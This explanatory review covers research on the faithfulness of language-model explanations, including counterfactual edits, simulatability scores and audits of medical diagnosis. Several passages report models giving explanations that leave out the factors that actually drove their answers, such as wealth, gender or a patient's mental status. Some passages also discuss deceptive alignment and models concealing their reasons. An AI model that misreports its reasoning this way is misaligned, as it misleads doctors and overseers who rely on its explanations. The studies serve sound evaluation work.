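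The measure is based on weight of evidence, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes as the amount that evidence adds to the log-odds of a hypothesis. Pleuritic pain, for example, adds 2.77 to the log-odds of an infarct. Zhao and Daumé treat the model's answer as the hypothesis and the whole explanation as the evidence:

Consistency = log (P(explanation given the question and the answer) ÷ P(explanation given the question and the opposite answer))

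The probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on its length. In their experiments, they therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the calculation around:

Consistency = log-odds of the answer given the question and the explanation − log-odds of the answer given the question alone

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that a review is genuine. If adding the explanation to the prompt raises this to 95%, or 19 to 1, the score is 1.56. If it lowers the probability to 60%, the score is −0.98, even though the model still considers the review genuine. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if it scores above 2, which means it multiplies the odds by at least 7.4, and inconsistent if it scores below 0.

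Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained to detect fake reviews, scored 93% to 94% on a standard accuracy measure when tested on hotel and product reviews. Although the models were usually right about the reviews, most of their explanations were inconsistent, meaning that they made the model less confident in its own answer. This happened in 62% of cases for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral.

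These figures don't measure the share of explanations that misreported the models' reasons. The calculation starts from the model's odds after it has read the whole review, so an explanation that accurately repeats something the model has already taken into account should barely change those odds. A small negative score could then come from the altered prompt alone. Wording did affect the scores. When Zhao and Daumé compared three versions of the prompt, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of explanations was as low as 0.21 to 0.33 for one pair of prompts, so only about 60% to 67% of pairs of explanations stayed in the same order.

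They then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. For each review, they generated 80 explanations, scored them, and paired some of the best with some of the worst. Direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair, raised the average consistency score by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The paper also reports this as an improvement of 43% to 292%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that includes negative numbers. On the hotel reviews, Mistral's average remained below zero after training, partly because even its best explanations had averaged below zero.

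Zhao and Daumé tested whether the new explanations were more faithful by training a second "student" model to imitate the first. The student learned from 10 or 20 reviews with the first model's answers and explanations, then predicted the first model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Its score was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with the more consistent explanations than with explanations from before the preference training.

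This suggests that the explanations became more informative, but not necessarily about the first model's reasoning. The first model was right about most reviews, so a student could have predicted its answers better just by learning what fake reviews look like. A model could also write an explanation that strongly supports its answer but cites a different reason from the one it used.

### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

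Another approach is to compare the model's reasons with those of human experts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this for models that judge which of two responses is better. They started with 1,000 comparisons that human experts had made and explained, and used GPT-5 to break each explanation into three to seven specific reasons. Each judge model had to list five reasons, most important first, and then give its verdict. Another model paired each human reason with at most one of the judge's and scored each match from 0 to 1.

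Rationale Consistency = total score of the matches ÷ number of human reasons, averaged over all comparisons

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called "Tips", with the message that people should play in advance to relieve stress. The experts and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini all preferred the second response. The experts noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, scoring 75%, and had checked the lengths of the advertisements. o3-mini, which scored 0%, praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether that was true.

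Across all the comparisons, o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about as often as o3 did, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on that measure. Using DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3 Plus to do the matching gave nearly identical scores.

The score measures how many of the experts' reasons the model found, so a valid reason that the experts overlooked does not raise the score, and a list of five reasons cannot fully match a list of seven. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. The paper describes correct verdicts with poor reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to conceal different goals. But a model can score low without such a motive, and o3-mini may just have relied on superficial features.

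Training can widen the gap between verdicts and reasons. Wang and colleagues trained one judge model with rewards for correct verdicts only, and another with a reward for its verdict multiplied by a reward for matching human reasons. Both learned to give correct verdicts about equally well, but their explanations diverged:

| | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
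|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, main set | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The researchers also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. With most of the weight on reasons, the model did slightly better on two standard tests of judging, but its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% when the rewards were multiplied. A model can therefore learn to give reasons that people would endorse, yet not use those reasons to reach its verdict.

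*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the underlying difficulty to the lack of a directly observable standard for faithfulness. Researchers can read a model's explanation, but they can't directly observe the reasons behind its answer to compare the two. Measures of the text alone can still show what a reader learns from it. If the notes record that the patient has no chest pain, but the explanation cites chest pain as evidence for an infarct, a doctor who relies on the explanation will be misinformed, whatever caused the model's answer. But an explanation could correctly cite chest pain as evidence for an infarct, give it the right weight and match a physician's reasons, even if the model put the probability of an infarct at 80% with or without the pain in the notes.

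## How can explanation and answer be tested against each other?

To find out whether explanations cite the evidence that influenced the answer, a tester can make many edits and, after each one, record how far the answer moved and whether the new explanation mentions the edit.

### Correlating shifts with mentions

In the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), Siegel and colleagues insert words into the input, as in the Counterfactual Test, but they keep every case instead of only those in which the answer changes. For each insertion, the shift T is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after it. The mention M is 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1:

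CCT = sum of (T − mean T) × (M − mean M) ÷ √(sum of (T − mean T)² × sum of (M − mean M)²)

Since M can only be 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to:

CCT = (mean T of mentioned words − mean T of unmentioned words) ÷ standard deviation of T × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned)

Suppose that four insertions shift a model's probabilities by 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and that only the first two change its top answer. The standard deviation of the shifts is 0.26. The scores then depend on which words the explanations mention:

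| Words mentioned | Mean shift, mentioned | Mean shift, unmentioned | CCT | Failures on the Counterfactual Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0 of 2 |
| First and third | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 1 of 2 |
| All four | 0.35 | – | Undefined | 0 of 2 |

Explanations that mention every inserted word always pass the Counterfactual Test, but M then never varies, so the CCT formula divides zero by zero. A model that repeated nearly all of its input would get a defined but low score, because it would leave only a tiny share of the words unmentioned.

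Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models in 2024. These are the results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained after answering:

| Task | Failures on the Counterfactual Test | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two sentences (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

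ECQA had the lowest failure rate on the Counterfactual Test but also the lowest correlation, because its explanations were long and repetitive. The model probably learned to write them from the 20 examples in its prompt, which included explanations written by people. For ECQA, those explanations are long because they both justify the right answer and refute the wrong ones. A low failure rate can therefore depend on the instructions the example writers received.

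Having the model explain before answering raised the correlation to 0.238 on ComVE but lowered it to 0.304 on e-SNLI and 0.038 on ECQA.

The CCT still checks only whether a word appears in the explanation. The illogical explanation about "joyous" horses counts in the model's favor because it mentions a word that shifted the probabilities by 0.7.

### Long explanations and rare changes

The CCT requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) replaced the size of the shift with whether the top answer changed. They called the correlation between this and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion the phi-CCT, and computed it for 75 models from 13 families, including open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Across combinations of model, task and prompt, the phi-CCT accounted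 for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%. So the CCT improved on the Counterfactual Test mainly by including insertions that had little effect, and much less by measuring the exact size of each shift.

Both correlations have a weakness of their own. Call the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention the hit rate, H, and the share of other insertions that they mention the false-alarm rate, F. If k is the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others, then:

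phi-CCT = √k × (H − F) ÷ √((H × k + F) × ((1 − H) × k + 1 − F))

The score therefore depends on how often the insertions change the answer, which is mostly a matter of which words the tester chose. Suppose that a model writes long explanations under one prompt and short ones under another:

| Explanations | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
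|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Short | 50% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The long explanations score higher when answer changes are common, but the short ones score twice as high when changes are rare, as they are in practice. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and its concise explanations scored as more faithful than its comprehensive ones on both the CCT and the phi-CCT.

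Siegel and colleagues propose an alternative, F-AUROC, that doesn't depend on how common the changes are. They prompt each model for explanations of five different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one prompt that doesn't specify a length. They plot the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each prompt as a point, then measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The result is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if the explanations can perfectly separate influential words from the rest. A model that could produce both kinds of explanation in the table would score about 0.84.

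They also proved that a model whose mentions have no statistical connection with influence can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test, but can't score above 0 on the two correlations or 0.5 on F-AUROC. A model therefore can't do well on those three measures just by repeating the input. They acknowledge that other tricks are still possible. All the insertions are adjectives or adverbs, so a model trained to do well on these tests might learn to mention adjectives and adverbs and little else.

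Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks. But large models still failed in some cases. Qwen 2.5 was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked to judge whether the man was outdoors. It assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral", explaining that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation didn't mention "greyish", and it used the same fact about sweeping to support a different answer.

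The trend with size may not extend beyond these common-sense problems, where an accurate model's real reasons are likely to be ones that people would also find plausible. A larger model could score better just because it gets more answers right for ordinary reasons. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing models on tasks where they have an incentive to hide their reasons.

### Editing concepts instead of words

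Random adjectives are a poor substitute for medical evidence. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, edit whole concepts, such as a patient's vital signs. They use GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. They then calculate two numbers for each concept:

Causal effect = average relative entropy between the answers after the edit and the answers before it

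Explanation-implied effect = average share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer

Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. A question may contain only a few concepts, so the researchers estimate the correlation with a statistical model that pools information from all the questions.

On 30 medical licensing exam questions, edited only by removing concepts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% credible intervals were wide, from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the results don't establish that the older model was more faithful than the newer ones.

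Individual questions are more revealing. In one, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, and the notes describe her as anorexic but alert and oriented. She insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. These are three of the concepts that Matton and colleagues measured for Claude:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
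|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never cited it. A doctor who read them would probably conclude that her vital signs mattered most.

Using this method, Matton and colleagues also found unmentioned influences in questions about social stereotypes. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03. Their wealth had an effect of 0.64, but no explanation cited it. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had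 asked for help. They suspect that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that the model then attributes this to ambiguity in its explanations.

GPT-4o's faithfulness score on that question was −0.34. A direct calculation from the question's three concepts gives −0.50, and the difference presumably comes from pooling, which pulls the scores of unusual questions toward the average. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, like the chest pain and the scan of the clot, because deleting the mention of pain may leave the answer unchanged.

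The same problem affects a larger medical study, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), which asked six models to answer 150 exam questions and cite five key concepts for each answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time and counted a concept as causal if deleting it changed the answer. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met this test. The rate was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, and models that gave the same answer more consistently had lower rates.

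Bolla and colleagues conclude that correct and consistent answers often come from shortcuts, but their results may have a simpler explanation. A change of answer is a crude measure. On an easy question, several findings may support the right answer so strongly that deleting any one of them doesn't change it. For MiniMax-M2.5, the rate was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. A model that often changes its answer when the same question is repeated will also change it after some deletions by chance, which would raise its score. In the paper's own worked example, two of the three concepts that counted as causal were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The model had inferred both, and neither appears in the paper's summary of the patient's findings, so it is unclear what the deletions removed.

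### Predicting the answer to a changed input

These tests all ask whether an explanation mentions the right things. Mayne and colleagues instead test whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question from the same dataset, with at most two features changed, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
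3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the answer to the similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers run the model under test on the similar question and check the predictions.

They call the resulting measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

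If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so NSG is 33%. An NSG of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative NSG means they mislead the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, and raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

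Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes answered the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate the highest NSG possible for each. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 36% against an estimated maximum of 78%, and Gemma 3 27B had 35% against 91%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Much of the gain might come from reading any sensible argument for the model's answer. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. The researchers interpret this drop, which was consistent across families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, explanations from other models still provided about nine-tenths of the gain.

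Some explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Its choice killed the men both times, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in their summary that its explanations never mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

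#### Why not use hints?

In hint tests like Young's, researchers check whether a model that follows a hint in the prompt acknowledges it. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests become less informative as models improve, because there is nothing to test when a model ignores the hint. They report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such hints, and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's system card, Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". NSG avoids the problem because even a perfect model should give different answers to patients whose symptoms differ in relevant ways.

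The problem is real but only partial, since Young could still collect thousands of cases of models following hints in 2026. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had to let some hints point to the correct option. They could not use only wrong answers, as earlier studies often had, because Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a wrong answer consistently.

#### What the predictor already knows

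NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers. They chose test items so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference, and two sets of explanations of very different quality produced the same score.

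The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors would have to use the explanations. The best explanations only revealed the hidden names. One that linked Class_0 with "surgeon" beat every real method, though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

NSG is less exposed to the second problem because the predictor sees the original answer under both conditions. It also subtracts how well the predictor does without the explanation. But a low NSG could still mean the predictor ignored a good explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors and including more cases where the tested model makes mistakes, since those cases depend most on the particular model.

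Subtracting the baseline can mislead when training changes the model's behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it stated in its explanations. This made the model's behavior more conventional, so predictors who never saw the rules improved from 73.0% to 78.5% accuracy. If accuracy with the explanation had stayed at, say, 85%, NSG would have fallen from 44% to 30% even though the explanations were no less accurate. NSG is therefore safer for comparing explanations of the same behavior than for comparing a model before and after such training.

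### Explaining unexpected behavior

Medical tables and moral dilemmas have a fixed set of features, but Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of any unexpected behavior that models show in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behavior and runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior recurs.

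When explaining a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min), Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The real range is 2 to 11. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to 1 in 30 responses, while presenting the function without the rest of the script had almost no effect. The parameter names had apparently misled the model.

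CHIVE turns these experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the behavior". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor then judges each claim after reading the conversation, with or without the model's explanation of its own behavior. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

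The results were much worse than those of Mayne and colleagues. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models on CHIVE's findings made their explanations more specific, but the specifics were often wrong. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which had predicted well from the conversation alone.

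The choice of cases probably explains much of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary classification questions, for which the obvious reason is often the real one. CHIVE looks for surprising behavior, so the obvious reason is more likely to be wrong. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Given this prompt, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the model picked the show in all 30 responses when it was first on the list and in 4 when it was last.

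Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behavior and each other's. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Predicting the effects of edits is a different task from writing explanations, and the researchers suggest that any advantage might emerge only with more training data.

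A tester can also have the model propose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often. When prompted with a rationale, the models made smaller edits that matched the evidence people had picked out. These explanations were more convincing but less faithful, because the edits were less likely to change the answer.

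### Consistency between outputs and inner workings

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like the Counterfactual Test don't measure faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs without observing the process that produced them. A model might use one set of internal pathways to answer and another to explain, and the two outputs could still agree. It might even behave consistently in order to deceive. They therefore regard consistency between outputs as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results often differed between tests, which would be odd if all the tests measured the same property.

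Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, masks different combinations of words in the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The closer the two sets of contributions are, the higher the score. They still describe this as a measure of self-consistency, because similar contributions don't prove that the model used the same reasoning for both.

Siegel and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that an edit does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word changes the answer, the answer depends on that word in that context, and a tester can check whether the explanation reflects this. They added that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee accuracy. One method was supposed to use a model's internal activity to detect when it gave an answer it "knew" was false, but later work found that the method often picked up features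 unrelated to knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues offer a more practical defense, that people mainly use explanations to understand how a model will behave in similar cases. If a doctor can read a model's explanation for one patient and correctly anticipate its answer for the next, the explanation has been useful, whatever happened inside the model. This is a good reason to measure prediction, but the defense covers only cases like the ones in the test. Because NSG is an average, a model could score well by explaining itself accurately for most patients while concealing its reasons for a few, and those few cases matter most to someone who wants to rule out deception.

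Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a predictor would do better with tools that interpret a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They tried three tools, all of which had helped researchers uncover hidden behavior in models specially trained to have it. On CHIVE's claims, the predictor did no better with any of them than it did from reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the claim concerned and the behavior, but seldom the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behavior. The researchers let the tools read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment itself.

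## What happens when findings are changed in a diagnostic case?

Medical knowledge often indicates which diagnoses a finding should favor, so a tester who edits a patient's notes can check the direction of a model's response as well as its size. Most studies have done this only for the models' answers, not their explanations. The most detailed is the July 2026 audit by Liao and colleagues, who hid selected findings from 900 cases in every possible combination and recorded how the models' preferences changed, without asking for explanations.

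### Hiding findings in combination

The researchers divided each case into evidence units, such as a symptom, a test result, a risk factor or a statement that something is absent. They selected eight units in each of 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of structured patient findings, and six in each of 400 cases from CupCase and MedCase, which resemble published case reports. Showing or hiding each unit gives 256 combinations for eight units and 64 for six. For each combination, five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters chose a diagnosis from a list by its option letter. The researchers then calculated each diagnosis's margin over its strongest alternative.

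Findings can have a joint effect on the margin that differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two findings, this difference is their interaction:

Interaction = margin with both − margin with the first only − margin with the second only + margin with neither

For a larger set of findings S, the calculation covers every subset T:

Interaction of S = sum over all T of (−1)^(size of S − size of T) × margin with T

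An interaction of zero means the effects add together, but a large interaction isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose infarction starts 1 unit ahead of both pneumonia and heart failure on the log scale. A fever raises pneumonia by 2 units, and swollen legs raise heart failure by 2.

| Findings shown | Infarction | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Margin of infarction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
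| Fever | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swollen legs | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 2, even though each finding has the same effect on its own disease whether or not the other is present. A model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would produce the same interaction. The margin depends only on the strongest rival, so once pneumonia has overtaken infarction, a second disease at the same level as pneumonia doesn't change it.

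Liao and colleagues therefore classified interactions by what each finding means for the diagnosis in question. Depending on the dataset, competition between diagnoses accounted for 46% to 52% of total interaction strength, and plausible support for the diagnosis for 42% to 54%. Those were the only two categories for CupCase and MedCase, so these datasets could not reveal misuse of evidence. In DDXPlus, 2.2% of the strength came from interactions in which an absent finding unexpectedly supported a diagnosis.

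Five medical reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid or shortcut-like. All five gave the same verdict on 77% of the interactions before discussing their disagreements. The sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate.

All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 that the researchers' rules had flagged as misuse of absent findings. In some, "no recent travel" increased a model's support for a diagnosis of an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, a model treated details about a rash or peeling skin as support for an inguinal hernia.

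Testing one finding at a time would have missed all 11. It requires only 9 versions of a DDXPlus case, but it captured 18% of the strength of the main interactions. Testing pairs as well requires 37 versions and found 4 of the 11. Adding sets of three found all 11, but this was guaranteed because the reviewers' sample came from that analysis.

Even an invalid interaction may not affect the final diagnosis. When the researchers removed the skin details from a hernia case, the margin for hernia rose by 2.25 and its rank stayed the same. The details had supported hernia in combination with certain other findings, but the diagnosis didn't depend on them. In a case of lupus, which often affects the skin, removing similar details lowered the margin by 7.50.

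#### A family history of myasthenia gravis

A relevant finding can also have too much influence. The researchers took notes of patients with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, and removed the family history of the disease. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B's margin for the disease fell by 9.50 but its top diagnosis stayed the same. BioMistral-7B's top diagnosis changed in another example, although its margin fell by only 6.13.

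Qwen's margin must have been above 9.50 for the disease to stay first, while BioMistral's must have been below 6.13. The margin is in natural logarithms, so a fall of 9.50 means the ratio of the disease's probability to its strongest rival's became about 13,000 times smaller. An affected relative makes the disease more likely, but hardly by that much. The notes also contained the disease's exact name, which was one of the options, so the models may have been matching words.

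### Absent findings

Deleting "no chest pain" does not assert chest pain, but a model might still respond to the text being shorter. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 cases, marking hidden findings "not specified" instead of deleting them.

The change made a large difference for some models. BioMistral had 1.38 suspicious interactions per case when findings were missing and 0.15 when the notes marked them "not specified", so most of its apparent misuse of evidence depended on how the findings were hidden. Qwen's figure fell only from 2.38 to 2.17. The researchers also checked which suspicious interactions persisted when they changed the prompt's wording and the order of the candidates. Reviewers confirmed 55% of the original 300 interactions as invalid, compared with 80% of the 120 that passed all the checks.

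Although irrelevant absences misled these small models, relevant ones can be very useful. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a set of 696 short cases that state which findings are present and which are absent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the number of absent findings increased, but fell as the number of present findings increased. A likely reason is that a symptom such as fatigue fits many diseases, while the absence of a symptom that a disease always causes rules that disease out, unlike an irrelevant absence such as "no recent travel" in a case of possible asthma.

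On rare diseases, Sonnet placed the correct diagnosis among its first three in 99.7% of cases but put it first in only 86.3%. In about one case in seven, it listed the right disease but ranked another above it. The paper attributes this to the model's prior toward common diseases. That prior is legitimate and causes mistakes only when the findings are strong enough that they should outweigh it, as DiagRare's are meant to be. The weakest of the five models tested had a cruder version of the problem. It was right in 31.6% of cases, and 278 of its 476 errors were the same common diagnosis, given to patients with 45 different diseases.

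### How far should one finding move a diagnosis?

A diagnosis can stay in first place while becoming much less certain. To measure this, You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use the Counterfactual Probability Gap:

Gap = P(diagnosis given the original case) − P(diagnosis given the edited case)

The measure is part of a system in which several copies of a model act as medical specialists. Each copy edits the findings it identifies as important to its diagnosis, then uses the resulting gap in a discussion with the others. In a test of 30 cases with Llama-3.1-8B, the full system diagnosed 13 correctly, compared with 7 without the editing step.

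When an edit left Llama's diagnosis unchanged, the probability of that diagnosis still fell in 78.8% of cases from MIMIC, a dataset of hospital patients with abdominal conditions, in 85.3% from published case reports and in 89.5% from a second set of emergency patients. The size of the fall depended on the type of edit. In the published reports, the median fall was 0.41 when a finding was negated and 0.26 when its intensity was changed. The shifts in MIMIC were smaller, and inserting a new finding produced the largest median shift, 0.16.

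These falls in probability don't establish that the model correctly identified its most important evidence, since rewriting a trivial detail might also lower the probability. Control edits to trivial details in the same cases would help to test this. A fall can also be the wrong response, because the probability of the diagnosis should usually rise when an edit makes a supporting symptom more severe. The analysis also leaves out cases in which the diagnosis changed, so it probably omits some of the largest shifts.

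Medical schools use script concordance tests to judge whether students adjust the likelihood of a diagnosis by the right amount. A student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns of a new finding and rates how far it raises or lowers the likelihood of that diagnosis, typically from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions, and the student gets more credit for ratings that more of the panel chose. If six clinicians chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, the usual scoring gives 1 point for +1, 0.5 for +2 and 0.17 for 0.

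A language model can take this test too, but its rating only describes the evidence and doesn't show whether its own diagnosis changed. To judge the model's answers by the panel's ratings, a tester should compare those ratings with the change in the model's log-odds after the finding is added.

### Edits that add no information

A model should not change its answer when it receives repeated or irrelevant information. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, published in September 2026, Feng and colleagues tested this with 1,050 published cases, each split into an average of 26 observations. The model saw one observation at a time and chose to wait for the next or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The prompt forbade explanations, so this study also measured only answers.

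The researchers inserted a repeated observation, a paraphrase of one or a clinically irrelevant sentence. They counted a flip if the final diagnosis changed, or if the model gave a diagnosis in one version and never committed to one in the other. They then repeated the test with a "harness", a system that controls when a model may answer. The ranges below cover the three kinds of insertion:

| Model | Flips, model alone | Original cases unanswered, model alone | Flips, with harness | Original cases unanswered, with harness |
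|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.3–9.7% | 2.7% | 1.6–1.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.9–13.3% | 16.4% | 2.7–3.8% | 6.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7–21.6% | 5.3% | 1.1–1.8% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.0–31.7% | 39.3% | 1.1–1.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6–31.5% | 59.8% | 3.1–3.4% | 8.4% |

The two models with the most flips also left the most cases unanswered, so some of their flips may reflect uncertainty about when to answer rather than about which disease the patient had. The study also has no measure of how often answers flip when the unedited cases are rerun, so ordinary variation could account for some flips in every model.

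The harness first retrieves notes on how to tell the candidate diagnoses apart. When the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews it and quotes the supporting observations. The harness accepts the diagnosis only if the reviewer approves it and every quotation matches the patient's record exactly. On 200 cases, removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 percentage points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9.

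However, not all of the improvement came from checking evidence. Without the notes or the reviewer, the harness's way of formatting and processing responses still raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 46.5% to 75.0%, but it lowered accuracy for the other four models.

#### The order of the evidence

Each case also has a point where the evidence is first enough to single out the correct diagnosis. Three models had to agree on its exact position, and medically trained students approved 94% of 200 sampled cases. The researchers shuffled the observations before that point and left the rest in place.

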